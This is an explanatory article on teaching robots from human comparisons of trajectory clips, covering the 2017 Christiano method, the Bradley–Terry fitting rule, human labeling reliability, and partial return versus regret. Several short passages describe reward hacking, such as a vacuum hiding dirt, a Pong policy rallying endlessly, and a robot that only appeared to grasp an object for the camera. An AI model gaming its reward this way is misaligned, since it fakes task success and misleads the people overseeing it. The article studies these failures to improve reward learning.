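# Learning robot behavior from human preference comparisons over trajectories

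## How a robot learns from comparisons of its behavior

In preference-based reward learning, a person watches pairs of short recordings of a robot and picks the better one in each pair. A program fits a scoring function to those choices, and the robot then practices until its behavior scores well. Nobody has to define good behavior in code. Much later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested a version of the method on simulated robots and video games. By 2026, robotics groups were using methods derived from it on physical arms that fold shorts and set tables.

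A robot arm might be given the task of picking up a soda can. A camera and joint sensors produce new readings many times a second, and each time a controller chooses how the motors should move. This controller is the *policy*, a function that maps the robot's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. One attempt to pick up the can is a *rollout*, and the ordered record of its observations and actions is a *trajectory*. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the second and a half in which the gripper closes, and a *clip* is the video of a segment.

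Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. It needs a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to every moment. For a robot learning to lift a can, the reward might be 0 while the can is on the bench and 1 once it is in the air. The learning algorithm repeatedly runs the policy with small variations and adjusts it so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. The algorithm has no other information about the task, so if the reward function describes the wrong task, more training will make the policy better at that task instead of the intended one.

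### Why ask for comparisons

An untrained arm almost never lifts the can, so under the 0-or-1 reward nearly every rollout totals zero, and the totals don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Engineers therefore add hints, such as points for bringing the gripper close, but the arm can then collect points by hovering next to the can forever. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulty of balancing the goal against such hints as one of four reasons why rewards are hard to write. The second is reward hacking, where the robot earns the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. The third is that some events must never happen, which calls for an infinite penalty that standard algorithms cannot process. The fourth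 is that trade-offs, such as speed against care, need weights that nobody knows beforehand.

Demonstrations avoid all that. A person steers the arm to the can a few dozen times, and the policy copies the motions, or a program infers a reward that would explain them. But somebody must be able to do the task with the robot's body. That is reasonable for a can and a single arm, but Christiano and colleagues had in mind robots with many joints and shapes unlike a human's, whose behavior people can judge but hardly steer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that policies learned from demonstrations struggle to outdo the demonstrator, that a set of demonstrations does not generally determine a single reward, and that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine.

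A person could also score each clip from 0 to 10. In principle, a score holds more information than a choice between two clips, though Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can convey the extra information reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also removed human inconsistency by having a program supply the exact total reward of every clip. Even then, a scoring function fitted to these totals did much worse on the robot tasks than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither approach was consistently better.

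Comparisons also have drawbacks. A choice between two clips gives about one bit of information, showing which clip the person prefers but not by how much or why. Learning therefore takes hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and the person can only judge things the robot has already done. The difficulty for the person also depends on what is being compared. Choosing between two possible next movements of the arm requires foreseeing how the attempt will end, while a recording of a trajectory shows the result. Wirth and colleagues therefore rate trajectory comparisons as the least demanding kind for the person. They are harder for the algorithm, which has to determine which moments in the recording led to the preference.

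### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built a system of three processes that run in parallel without waiting for one another.

1. The policy acts. It controls the robot in simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The reward comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number.
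2. A person compares. A program cuts segments out of the recent trajectories and shows them in pairs to the *evaluator*. Each pair is a *query*, and the clips last one to two seconds. The evaluator can choose either clip, call it a tie, or say that the two are impossible to compare. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program throws incomparable pairs away.
3. The reward model changes. A fitting procedure adjusts it to agree with all the answers collected so far, and the policy goes on training against the new version.

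In the can example, the early clips would show an arm flailing. In one of them the gripper happens to drift toward the can, and the evaluator picks that one. After enough such choices, the reward model assigns higher reward to moments when the gripper is near the can, and the policy starts to keep it there. The next clips show the arm near the can, sometimes knocking it and sometimes straddling it with open fingers, so the evaluator's choices begin to provide information about grasping. The comparisons progress from reaching to grasping without anyone planning it, because the clips always come from the current policy.

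Training also fails if people stop answering queries too soon. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the policy keeps reaching situations nobody has judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and the policy learns to seek out situations whose reward the model overestimates. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to score. Christiano and colleagues saw the same problem when they gathered all their queries at the beginning of training, and concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

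The reward model makes this method practical. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could reasonably watch. Leike and colleagues estimate that the evaluator judges around 0.1% of it, and the reward model scores the rest.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

The fitting step needs a link between the reward model, which gives numbers to moments, and the evaluator, who gave a verdict on whole clips. The usual link has two parts. Add up the rewards within each segment; this sum is the segment's *partial return*. Then assume that the chance of preferring one clip rises smoothly with the difference between the two sums. For clips A and B with partial returns R_A and R_B, the Bradley–Terry model puts it this way:

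P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose clip A shows the gripper closing around the can, and the reward model assigns its four moments rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, a total of 3. In clip B the gripper stays open beside the can, and the four moments get 0.5 each, a total of 2. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, the predicted chance that the evaluator picks A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. If the evaluator picked A, the prediction was correct but well short of 1, so the fitting procedure slightly raises the rewards for A's moments and lowers those for B's. If the evaluator picked B, it makes a larger change in the opposite direction. Fitting repeats this over all recorded answers until the predictions match them as closely as possible.

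Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 5 gives 0.993. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every moment changes no prediction, so comparisons between them cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the policy trains on it. They compare the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

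The rule predicts implausibly few mistakes on easy pairs. At a gap of 10, it predicts one wrong answer in about 22,000, but real evaluators misjudge or press the wrong key at some steady rate, however obvious the pair. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that evaluators answer one comparison in ten at random. The 0.73 in the example then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and no predicted probability can exceed 0.95.

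### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues began with eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task has a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only for grading. For six of the tasks, the evaluators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and knew nothing about the algorithm. For the other two, an author did the comparisons because time was short. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. With about 700 comparisons, the learned policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

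The researchers also ran the loop with *synthetic labels*, answers that a program computes from the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On one task, which used a simulated walking robot called Ant, they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward tends to credit behavior that usually comes before success, which may make it easier to learn from.

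These results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Each human-feedback curve shows a single training run, while the other curves average five. The policies also matched a modified reward, because the researchers had removed the original penalty on large motor torques, which evaluators can't see in a video.

In the better-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward existed. It learned to land upright each time from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip. A second robot, Half-Cheetah, learned from 800 comparisons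 to move forward on one leg. The researchers made all the comparisons for both tasks themselves, and the evidence is the videos, since there was no true reward to grade against. The same post includes a failure in which a robot only appeared to grasp an object from the camera's position.

### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, wanted to train swarms of small robots, for which no good simulator existed and whose individual members no human could impersonate. In their *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used an estimate fitted to the rankings to find its next candidate. The aim was to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. The group's *APRIL* (2012) chose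 each new demonstration by how useful the expert's ranking of it was likely to be. On two small test problems, with a program playing the expert, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that started from an expert demonstration. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that began in the same state, again with an automated expert. Christiano and colleagues (2017) combined the basic approach of Akrour's group with Wilson's comparisons of short clips, but dropped the shared starting state and used neural networks and real people. They gathered around a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, for less than ten times the human effort, because clips are quick to watch. A survey by Wirth and colleagues the same year gave the existing algorithms a common framework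 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The term reinforcement learning from human feedback came later, and many authors use the two interchangeably.

### Robotics in 2026

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that the question of which run is better overall often has no good answer. When a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula, for example, it may use its gripper fingers in one run, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. So they show evaluators recordings of two complete runs by a real robot and let them name the qualities they want to judge, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better run for each. On the toast task, evaluators gave 1,477 such answers for 295 pairs, using 41 labels. The reward model takes the name of the quality as an extra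 input and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule. Across four tasks on a physical arm, the resulting policies beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average.

Other groups keep the preferences but drop other parts of the 2017 method. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, use no reward model. For each way of folding a garment, they take 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold and 60 of a fold the user does not want, and tune an existing policy directly on the contrast. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, train one general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, without hiring people to compare them. They automatically rank a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same instruction, and a video played forward above the same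 video partly rewound. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test on real robot data with the same success-over-failure labels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, get the comparisons from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together. They used those comparisons to train a Mobile ALOHA robot on three manipulation tasks entirely on the physical machine.

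## How well people judge short clips

The training loop relies on a person watching two clips and giving a sensible answer. How often that happens depends on both the person and how the researchers set up the question. They choose the clips' length and playback speed, what the evaluator should look for, and which answers to offer. Experiments support some of these choices, while others are based on reasoning or habit.

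### Clip length and playback

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for robot tasks and 1.7-second clips for Atari games. They chose these lengths based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people took a while just to understand the situation, so cutting a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, answer time rose roughly linearly with clip length. They aimed for the shortest clip in this linear range, which was long enough for the evaluator to understand the situation.

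That extra time brings diminishing returns. Longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame, presumably because neighboring frames look alike and one answer covers them all. On the robot tasks, comparisons of single frames worked much worse than the same number of comparisons of clips. A program gave the answers in that test, so the result reflects how much information a comparison carries, not human perception.

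Clips short enough for people to judge quickly may be too short to judge well. In the Atari game Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their color and avoiding enemies. A policy trained with synthetic labels eventually performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but a policy trained with 5,500 human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing. This is plausible, but they had only one training run with human comparisons.

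In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had participants rate clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that 50 simulator steps were too few to judge its behavior. They allowed up to 200 steps, but no more, because much longer clips make the reward harder to learn. For Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, 50 steps covered a whole attempt. Step counts therefore don't carry over between tasks. Steps also differ in duration, and the 1.5-second clips in the 2017 experiments held from 15 to 60 of them. It is safer to base clip length on how long the behavior takes, such as one full hop. The Hopper clips also ended early if the robot fell, so a short clip usually meant a failure, and people could have judged some clips by their length alone.

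The best measurements of how playback speed affects people's judgments come from a much simpler task than comparing clips. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, had crowd workers watch a program move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. Workers caught 53% of the wrong moves when the program moved every 1.5 seconds or every second, but only 22% when it moved every half second. These figures exclude workers who responded to fewer than half the moves. With them included, the rate was 42% at 1.5 seconds and 14% at half a second. The workers had to respond before the next move, and people comparing two clips don't, so these figures don't predict error rates for clips, but they are a good reason to slow down fast motion and offer a replay button.

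### Instructions and answer buttons

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they actually saw. They also explained what "better" meant. For Hopper, the robot's center had to move to the right, and its height mattered only as a tiebreaker. For Ant, standing upright mattered more than speed. For Reacher, staying at a medium distance from the target throughout was better than being near it for part of the clip and far from it for another part. Contractors judging Atari games first played each game for five minutes and were told to ignore how many lives the player had left.

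Rules like these probably make answers more consistent, but they also mean the contractors were applying the researchers' preferences. The experiments tested how well people can apply a short set of criteria to video, and are weaker evidence of what people would choose on their own. The rule about judging only visible events also matters for the Bradley–Terry model, which adds up rewards within the clip. Without that rule, people might judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior.

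The instructions also told evaluators to press "tie" if, for example, a simulated pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and "can't tell" if it had swung off the screen. A tie gives information because it pulls the two predicted totals together, while "can't tell" only removes a pair that would otherwise have produced a guess. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person judging 1.25-second clips of a simulated drone couldn't tell for 64 of 1,064 pairs and called another 76 ties. With only two buttons, about 13% of the answers would have been close to coin flips. None of these groups compared the same evaluators with and without the extra buttons, so the argument for adding the buttons is sensible but untested.

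### Ratings or comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores, but they didn't run a controlled trial with people. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues ran one in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*. Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. The robot made its first catch after an average of 19 attempts in the comparison group and 36 in the star group. It caught the ball in 30% of all attempts with comparisons and 18% with stars.

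Star ratings and comparisons need different learning algorithms, so comparisons might have won because of their algorithm rather than the people judging. To check, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. The advantage of comparisons disappeared. The first catch took 28 attempts with comparisons and 24 with scores, a difference well within chance, and scores gave the higher catch rate, 25% against 19%. This suggests that comparisons had won because people were doing the judging.

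Interviews suggest that the star ratings went wrong because participants changed their standards. Many gave high ratings to near misses at first, then reserved them for catches once the robot had managed one, so the same movement could earn five stars early on and fewer later. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy. However, ten people in that group thought they had made mistakes, mostly because two movements looked too similar or were hard to judge, and they had no tie button. The algorithms may also explain part of the result. The comparison system changed the robot's movement after every answer, while the star system waited for ten ratings, and participants didn't know about this delay.

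Kharyal and colleagues argue for ratings because they can show that two clips are both terrible, while someone comparing them can only call them equal. A comparison also requires watching two clips to give one answer. Their method, R4, asks people to sort single clips into classes and uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't matter whether "good" is a little or a lot better than "okay". On six simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat three comparison-based methods when each received the same number of answers, which meant R4 used half as many clips. However, a program with fixed standards supplied those answers, rather than people.

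Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings from eight people, who chose their own scales and used 4 to 12 classes. R4 learned more from these ratings than an earlier rating method did. The trial had no group making comparisons, so it doesn't show which format suits people better. On that question, they rely on a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues, in which people reported less effort and had more success with ratings than with comparisons.

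Ratings look reasonable for a fixed collection of clips, where one person can see the range before starting. When the robot improves during labeling, the cup-and-ball result is a strong reason to prefer comparisons, because people's standards change as the robot improves. R4 ignores the distance between classes, but it would still learn the wrong order if a person rated early clips generously and later ones harshly.

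### Consistency and agreement

The simplest way to test an evaluator is to show them the same pair of clips twice. In the user study for *FARPLS* (2024), a labeling interface, 42 people each compared 115 pairs of recordings of a robot arm picking up and placing objects, and ten of those pairs were repeats. People who saw two plain videos side by side gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 89% for those who used the full interface, which adds information about each recording.

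Repeat consistency gives a rough estimate of a person's error rate. If each answer has the same independent chance of departing from the person's settled judgment, two answers to the same pair match when both are right or both are wrong. An error rate of 12% gives a match rate of 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79, which is the repeat consistency for plain video. The true error rate surely varies by pair, with few mistakes on obvious pairs and many on close ones. The estimate also misses mistakes that a person makes the same way every time.

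Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much in judging how consistent their answers will be. In the *FARPLS* study, average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with plain video and 5.3 with the full interface. That difference could easily be chance, even though the full-interface group was clearly more consistent. Careful answers can also take longer than the three to five seconds people needed in the 2017 experiments. The plain-video group in *FARPLS* spent about 12 seconds on each pair.

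Researchers have measured agreement between evaluators less often. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) provides the closest figures, from four people who scored scenes of a robot moving near people. Each person scored 200 scenes twice, and every pair of people had at least 609 scenes in common. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and treats small differences in score as less serious than large ones. On the first of two questions, people's agreement with themselves was "almost perfect". Agreement between people was mostly "substantial", one band lower, and only "moderate" for one pair. Agreement was generally lower on the second question, which also involved how the robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. The researchers thought that people might hold different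 views about that. Agreement on comparisons could be higher or lower than on these scores, but the pattern is a reason not to pool answers from several people as if one person had given them.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

Inconsistent judgments matter only if they make the robot learn worse. On the 2017 robot tasks, human answers were usually slightly less useful than synthetic ones, except on Ant. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues list three possible reasons: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labeling, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training. Only the mistakes concern how well an individual judges clips. In the driving game Enduro, human labels worked better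 than the game's own reward because people gave credit for any progress toward passing a car.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, In-Context Preference Learning. A language model writes six reward functions as code, and a policy trains on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst, and the language model uses those choices to write six new functions. Five rounds require the equivalent of 49 comparisons. The researchers ran the system with volunteers and with a program that chose according to the true score, and compared both with a version that generated the same number of reward functions without feedback.

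| Simulated task | Gain when a program chose | Gain when a person chose |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| ShadowHand | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Average | 27.4% | 18.0% |

Yu and colleagues report an average human gain of 18.4%, but their figures for the five tasks average 18.0%. Even 18.0% overstates how well people did, because Quadcopter scores varied so much between runs that the percentages for that task mean little. Without Quadcopter, the averages are 21.1% for the program and 8.7% for people. On Humanoid and AllegroHand, the human gains were far smaller than the variation between runs. But the two trials also differed in ways unrelated to the evaluator. The program's trial used GPT-4, while the human trial used GPT-4o, a later model. The researchers also credited the program with the best policy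 from any round, but credited people only with policies they had picked.

An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), describes one volunteer's mistakes in detail. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and the first six policies had true scores of 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer rejected the two worst, which mostly spun around, and correctly saw that two others were slower than the best two. The volunteer judged speed by how quickly a robot ran out of view, but the best two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9. In the fourth round, the volunteer again chose the second best, with 6.4 instead of 6.8. The policy still improved overall, and the volunteer's last choice scored 7.0. This volunteer was good at rejecting bad behavior but unreliable at ranking good behavior,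 which would become a bigger problem as training goes on and all the clips get better.

Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the recordings whether it had obeyed. But people can judge some things that no program can score. For a humanoid that should "jump like a real human", a volunteer chose a robot that was trying to jump with both legs, though it hadn't yet left the ground, over one that got off the ground by lifting one leg. Later policies bent both knees and jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final video to the best one produced without feedback. Even with that majority, two viewers chosen at random would have agreed only 73% of the time.

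Many papers test their methods only on synthetic labels. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. Synthetic labels are easy to produce and repeatable, and they are a fair way to compare two fitting procedures. But the program that generates them uses the exact total reward, while people have to judge things like speed from a video, and they get tired and change their standards. To narrow this gap, B-Pref, a widely used benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, simulates mistakes, for instance by reversing a fixed share of answers at random.

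Random reversals do little harm because they cancel out as answers accumulate. Kharyal and colleagues prove a version of this for R4, which can recover the correct order from noisy ratings provided that better clips still get higher ratings on average. People's mistakes often don't cancel out. If robots running diagonally look slow from a particular camera position, they will look slow in every clip filmed from there, and further answers will only reinforce the reward model's error. A method that handles 10% random errors well can therefore still fail with a person who is wrong 10% of the time. Simulated ratings are sometimes close enough to human ones. On Reacher, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, but finding this out required testing it with people.

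### When a person and a reward function disagree

When a person and a hand-written reward disagree, the reward may be wrong. Merk and colleagues wanted a drone to fly a powerloop, a vertical loop flown under power. Their hand-written reward favored speed along a circle and penalized jerky commands and leaving the plane of the loop. They had a person compare 1,000 pairs of clips and checked which clip in each pair had the higher reward.

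| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the evaluator and the reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward was at fault, since people judge a maneuver as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and look, which are hard to put into a formula. They point out that the evaluator had also designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement.

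Familiarity doesn't prevent careless mistakes, but they probably don't explain most of the gap. If the reward had matched the person's settled judgment perfectly, the person would have had to answer wrongly 39% of the time. Someone with that error rate would give the same answer to a repeated pair only about 52% of the time, far below the 79% in the *FARPLS* study. With the 12% error rate estimated from that study, the reward would match the person's settled judgment on only about 64% of pairs. Drone clips may be harder to judge than clips of a robot arm, but the error rate would have to be more than three times as high for mistakes to explain the whole gap.

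The person may instead have misjudged some clips consistently, which would be more serious. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer can see the shape of a flight but not its rotation rates or energy use, and that the impression depends on the camera angle. The reward penalized jerky commands, which may barely show in a 1.25-second video. When clips differed mainly in this way, the person could have confidently preferred the worse flight every time. The person also chose the first clip in 56% of the decided pairs in the table, more than chance would normally produce, while the first clip had the higher reward in 53%. If the clips appeared in random order, this suggests a slight bias toward whichever came first.

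The choice of pairs probably lowered the agreement too. The program picked many pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so the sample contained more hard cases than random pairs would have. The hand-written reward also never produced a tie, so a pair of clips with almost equal rewards counted as much as a pair with one crash and one perfect loop. The 60.7% therefore measures agreement on a difficult sample, not the reward's accuracy on drone flight in general.

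Policies trained on the person's answers and on answers computed from the hand-written reward both flew the loop, so this result doesn't show which was the better standard. Determining that would take more than one evaluator. Repeating some of the pairs would measure how carelessly the person answered, and showing the same flights from another angle would reveal misjudgments that depend on the camera. Merk and colleagues leave testing whether independent evaluators agree to future work.

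## What a person's answer means

A careful, consistent evaluator can still teach a robot the wrong thing, because a choice between two clips doesn't come with a reason. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip the car is heading for the wall but hasn't reached it. In the other it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. A person who counts only events inside the clips would choose the one with no damage, while a person who judges the driving would choose the escape. The designers of the program that fits a reward function to these choices have to assume one reading or the other. If they assume that people count events, and the person was judging the driving, the program will assign a higher reward to scraping the wall than to driving without damage.

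### Partial return and regret

The Bradley–Terry rule turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. The rule works with any score. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, used partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip.

Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how much the robot's choices during the segment cost it. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that the robot could still collect from state s until the task ends. If actions have predictable results, then:

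regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

The sum in brackets is the best total still possible after what the robot did in the segment. Regret is 0 for perfect behavior and positive if the robot makes any mistake. Lower regret is better, so the formula subtracts A's regret from B's.

Suppose every step costs 1 point until the robot reaches a goal, so V* is minus the number of steps remaining. Two three-step segments start 5 steps from the goal. In A the robot heads straight for the goal and ends 2 steps away, and in B it walks the wrong way and ends 8 steps away. Both partial returns are −3, so a program that compares partial returns gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of A is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 and the regret of B is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6, so a program that compares regrets gives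 A a 99.8% chance.

Almost anyone would pick A. A program that assumes partial return can fit that choice only by giving steps toward the goal a higher reward than steps away from it, although every step actually has the same reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that fitting partial return to regret-based answers produces a score for how good each action is. A robot can still succeed at the same task by following this score, but if somebody moved the goal, the score would lead the robot to the old location.

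Partial return and regret predict the same choices when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the V* terms for the start states cancel and those for the end states are zero. Comparing complete attempts from the same starting position therefore avoids the problem, but the videos are longer.

When outcomes are partly random, regret is the sum over all steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterward. If an arm flings a can across the room and it happens to land in the bin, the partial return is high, but the regret is the same as for an identical throw that missed, because the decision was the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either partial return or regret, depending on their training and the interface.

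### Which score fits people's choices

To compare the two scores, Knox and colleagues needed a task whose reward people knew. They used a 10-by-10 grid in which a delivery van loses 1 point per move, or 2 on brick. The van also gains 1 point for a coin, loses 1 for a roadblock, gains 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Online workers learned these amounts as dollars, drove the van themselves, and then compared pairs of three-move segments. Of 143 people, the researchers removed 58 for poor answers on a comprehension survey and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers.

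Regret predicted those answers better than partial return, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. People's actual choices had a typical probability of 56% under regret and 54% under partial return. Neither is impressive, though the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores favor different clips. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither prediction.

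The researchers also fitted a separate weight to the data for each part of the regret formula. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight was 0.94 for the last state's value and 0.53 for the first state's value. True regret would give both a weight of 1. People cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about what happened in it, but they made only about half the correction that regret requires for how good the robot's starting position was. Comparing clips that start in the same state, as in the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues, removes that source of error.

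### What the answers can reveal

Even if people could follow either rule perfectly, regret would be more informative than partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret, covering every possible pair, are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the person's own, which partial return does not guarantee.

When outcomes depend on luck, a person's comparisons may not show which action is better on average. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives 11 or −10 with equal chance. The gamble averages 0.5, so the robot should take it. If a win gave only 9, the gamble would average −0.5, and the robot should choose the safe action. A person who compares partial returns and never makes a mistake gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. Occasional mistakes would help,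 because the Bradley–Terry rule uses how often people make them to estimate the gap between two returns.

Another problem is that, under partial return, comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the reward's zero point. This matters when the robot can end the task early. If a program adds 2 to the van's reward of −1 per move, driving around forever earns more total reward than arriving. When the researchers fitted partial return to the 1,437 answers from the grid experiment's first round of data collection, the resulting policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. Fitting regret to the same answers produced a policy that scored 0.999. The researchers then added pairs in which one segment ended sooner than the other. With all the data, partial return and regret both produced near-perfect driving, but regret did so more often when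 there were few answers.

In tests with synthetic labels on 30 random grids, the choice between partial return and regret mattered less as segments got longer. Longer segments clearly helped partial return and made little difference to regret. At 20 steps the two performed about equally well, presumably because more of each action's consequences fell inside the segment. Twenty steps can cover a whole trip on a small grid, but a clip of one or two seconds covers very little of most robot tasks, so assuming partial return is probably riskiest with the usual short clips.

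Regret is much harder to compute than partial return. V* depends on the reward, so the program has to find the best possible behavior again whenever it adjusts the reward. On the grid, Knox and colleagues approximated this with a library of precomputed policies and a reward with only six adjustable weights. Such a library would be harder to build for a robot arm learning from camera images. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a 2023 method, contrastive preference learning, that assumes people's answers reflect regret but avoids this calculation by training the policy directly on those answers. They still consider partial return appealing, partly because it makes fitting a reward simpler.

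### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers to suit the formula. They taught participants the rewards of the delivery grid and tested three interventions:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to work out one of the two quantities and practiced with feedback. The question they then answered also named that quantity, so the effect of training includes the effect of a new question.
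- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

The table gives the share of answers that matched each score, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
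|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control groups matched regret better than partial return every time, which supports the 2022 finding. Showing people the numbers worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward, which makes asking for their preferences unnecessary. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it had a clear effect only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried rewording in a version of the grid with random teleports, with ten people per group, and neither new question significantly moved answers toward its intended score.

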